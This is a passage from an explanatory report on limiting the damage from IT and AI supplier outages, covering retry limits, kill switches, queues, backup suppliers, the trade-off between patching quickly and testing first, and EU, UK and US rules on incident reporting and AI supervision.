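A limit on retries can stop an overload from sustaining itself. The service described earlier could handle 300 requests a second and normally received 280. If clients may resend no more than 5% of their requests, the total peaks at 294 and the service can recover. That leaves spare capacity of only six requests a second, however, and the supplier can't easily enforce the limit on programs that its customers wrote.

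Operators can also control how fast users return. During an Azure outage in October 2025, Microsoft restored traffic gradually to avoid overloading services as they recovered, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025). In November 2026, its engineers again brought systems back in stages, as International Business Times' *Microsoft Outlook Down?* reports.

An off switch or bypass can limit the damage from a fault before anyone knows its cause. During its November outage, Cloudflare sent two of its internal services around the failing proxy, and errors fell about half an hour before engineers were confident of the cause. Cloudflare has since promised more switches that turn off a feature across its whole network.

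Staff also have to be able to reach the switch during an outage. In both of Cloudflare's outages, the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has now built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them. A drill is better evidence than a written plan, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a surprise outage, because they know the drill is coming.

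Travel Noire reports that, as a precaution, the FAA turned off the function involved in the ground stop on more than 60 other devices and suspended further installations. This should prevent an identical flood, but it delays the replacement of equipment that is itself becoming unreliable.

A queue limits the damage from an outage by holding work that can wait until service returns. Exchange Online normally tries to deliver a message for 24 hours before telling the sender that delivery has failed. During the November outage, which lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, Microsoft extended this limit to 48 hours. Under the usual limit, many of the earliest messages would have expired before Microsoft cleared the backlog. Microsoft later found no business email that had been permanently lost.

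Some personal email expired, although the opening summary of Microsoft's final report states that no email was lost. The messages were addressed to Outlook.com mailboxes that nobody had used for more than 30 days, and their senders received failure notices. Microsoft has not disclosed how many messages expired, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

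A queue can also create errors once service returns. According to PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026), companies that rerun automated work without checking its status may send duplicate requests. Giving each order a unique number lets the receiving system ignore the second copy, but neither the queue nor the number helps if the order is wrong.

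### After the failure

Krebs on Security asked companies hit by Cloudflare's outage what planned fallback they would use next time, "instead of decentralized improvisation". PocketOS had to improvise, which was possible only because payment records and emails existed outside the deleted database. With a planned fallback, every rental counter would have had a daily list of bookings.

Staff also have to remember how to work without the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real,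 a manual fallback weakens as people come to rely on the system, so staff need regular practice without it.

A second supplier costs money every day and may rarely be needed. In the earlier chain of three firms, a one-day stoppage of the scheduling service cost the parts maker $49,000 and the whole chain $200,000. Suppose a second scheduling service, kept on standby, costs $300 for each of 250 working days, or $75,000 a year, and prevents the entire loss. The standby is worth buying for the parts maker alone if it expects more than about 1.5 days of outage a year, and for the chain as a whole if it expects more than about 0.4 days. If the expected outage is between those figures, the garages and their customers would benefit from the standby, but the parts maker has no financial reason to pay for it unless they contribute.

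Customers with replaceable suppliers lost less in NotPetya and the American storms, which is evidence that alternatives help. Those suppliers were separate businesses with separate factories, whereas two AI services may be the same model under different brands, or different models in the same data centre.

If two services are each down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a shared cloud, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. A buyer should therefore ask which model and cloud each supplier uses before paying for the second one. Kim and colleagues found that even different models can give the same wrong answers, so a second supplier protects better against an outage than against a silent failure.

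### Patch now or test first

A company that learns of a security flaw can fix it quickly and risk an outage, or test the fix and leave the flaw open longer. Cloudflare's December outage began with this choice, as the company tried to protect its customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, before attackers could exploit it.

The best argument for installing patches quickly is that a company can recover from an outage but can't undo a theft of data. A public patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it sooner. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, so many of its victims were harmed because they had been slow to install the patch. FedScoop describes AI-powered attacks as multiplying around the world, which reduces the time companies can safely spend testing patches.

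Installing patches quickly has its own risks. A bad patch can disrupt every company that installs it, while most flaws are never used to attack a given company. The disruption spreads further when suppliers send the same patch to all their customers within minutes. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a routine attempt to keep up with attackers, and it did more damage in an hour than most attacks do. A rushed fix can also leave the original flaw open or add a new one.

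Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw. Suppose a breach would cost $50 million, an outage would cost $5 million, and three days of testing would cut the chance of an outage from 1% to 0.2%. Testing then saves $40,000 on average. If the chance of a breach is 0.1% a day, waiting three days costs an average of $150,000, so the company should patch at once. If the chance is 0.01% a day, waiting costs $15,000 and the tests are worth it. The saving from testing equals the cost of waiting when the chance of a breach is about 0.027% a day, though a real company would struggle to estimate its risk that precisely.

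Staged release makes it easier to balance patching quickly against testing first. A company can send an urgent patch to 1% of its machines, watch them for 20 minutes and then continue, which leaves the rest exposed for much less time than three days of tests would. It can also switch off the vulnerable function until the patch is ready. Both methods would catch a patch that immediately crashes machines, but not a defect like Microsoft's, which took months to appear.

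### Which rules apply to accidents

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including those that a malfunction causes indirectly. They normally have 15 days to report, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so the reporting duty applies to few systems yet. A separate duty to report serious incidents has covered developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act defines serious incidents as those that cause serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A month of misrouted parcels or an outage in ordinary software would probably not qualify.

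The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies whether or not AI is involved. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major technology incidents, whether an attack or an accident caused them. They must also test their defences and plan how to leave a critical supplier. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 suppliers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The law doesn't cover businesses outside finance, such as the parts maker and the garages. It is also poorly suited to silent failures, because a model can give bad answers without causing a disruption that a bank would recognise as an incident.

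Britain's regime for critical third parties allows regulators to set standards for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules, which took effect in January 2025, require suppliers to test their resilience and report serious incidents, but they apply only to suppliers the Treasury has designated. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none and asked it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The rules cover only a designated supplier's services to the financial sector.

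On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The framework fills a gap, because the model guidance that the OCC (2026) and two other regulators updated in April excluded generative AI and AI agents, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out.

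Under the OCC's framework, examiners consider what an AI system can do and whether its actions can be reversed. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also check whether a bank can suspend a system and undo its actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners are to ask whether human overseers have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. It adds that a single round of testing may not be enough for a system that keeps changing.

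That is close to the list of safeguards above, but the framework creates no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from it is not by itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding. Existing law still applies, so a bank whose agent misleads customers can be liable whatever the framework recommends. The framework covers how banks use AI and does not directly require AI suppliers to release updates in stages or tell other customers when one bank finds a fault.
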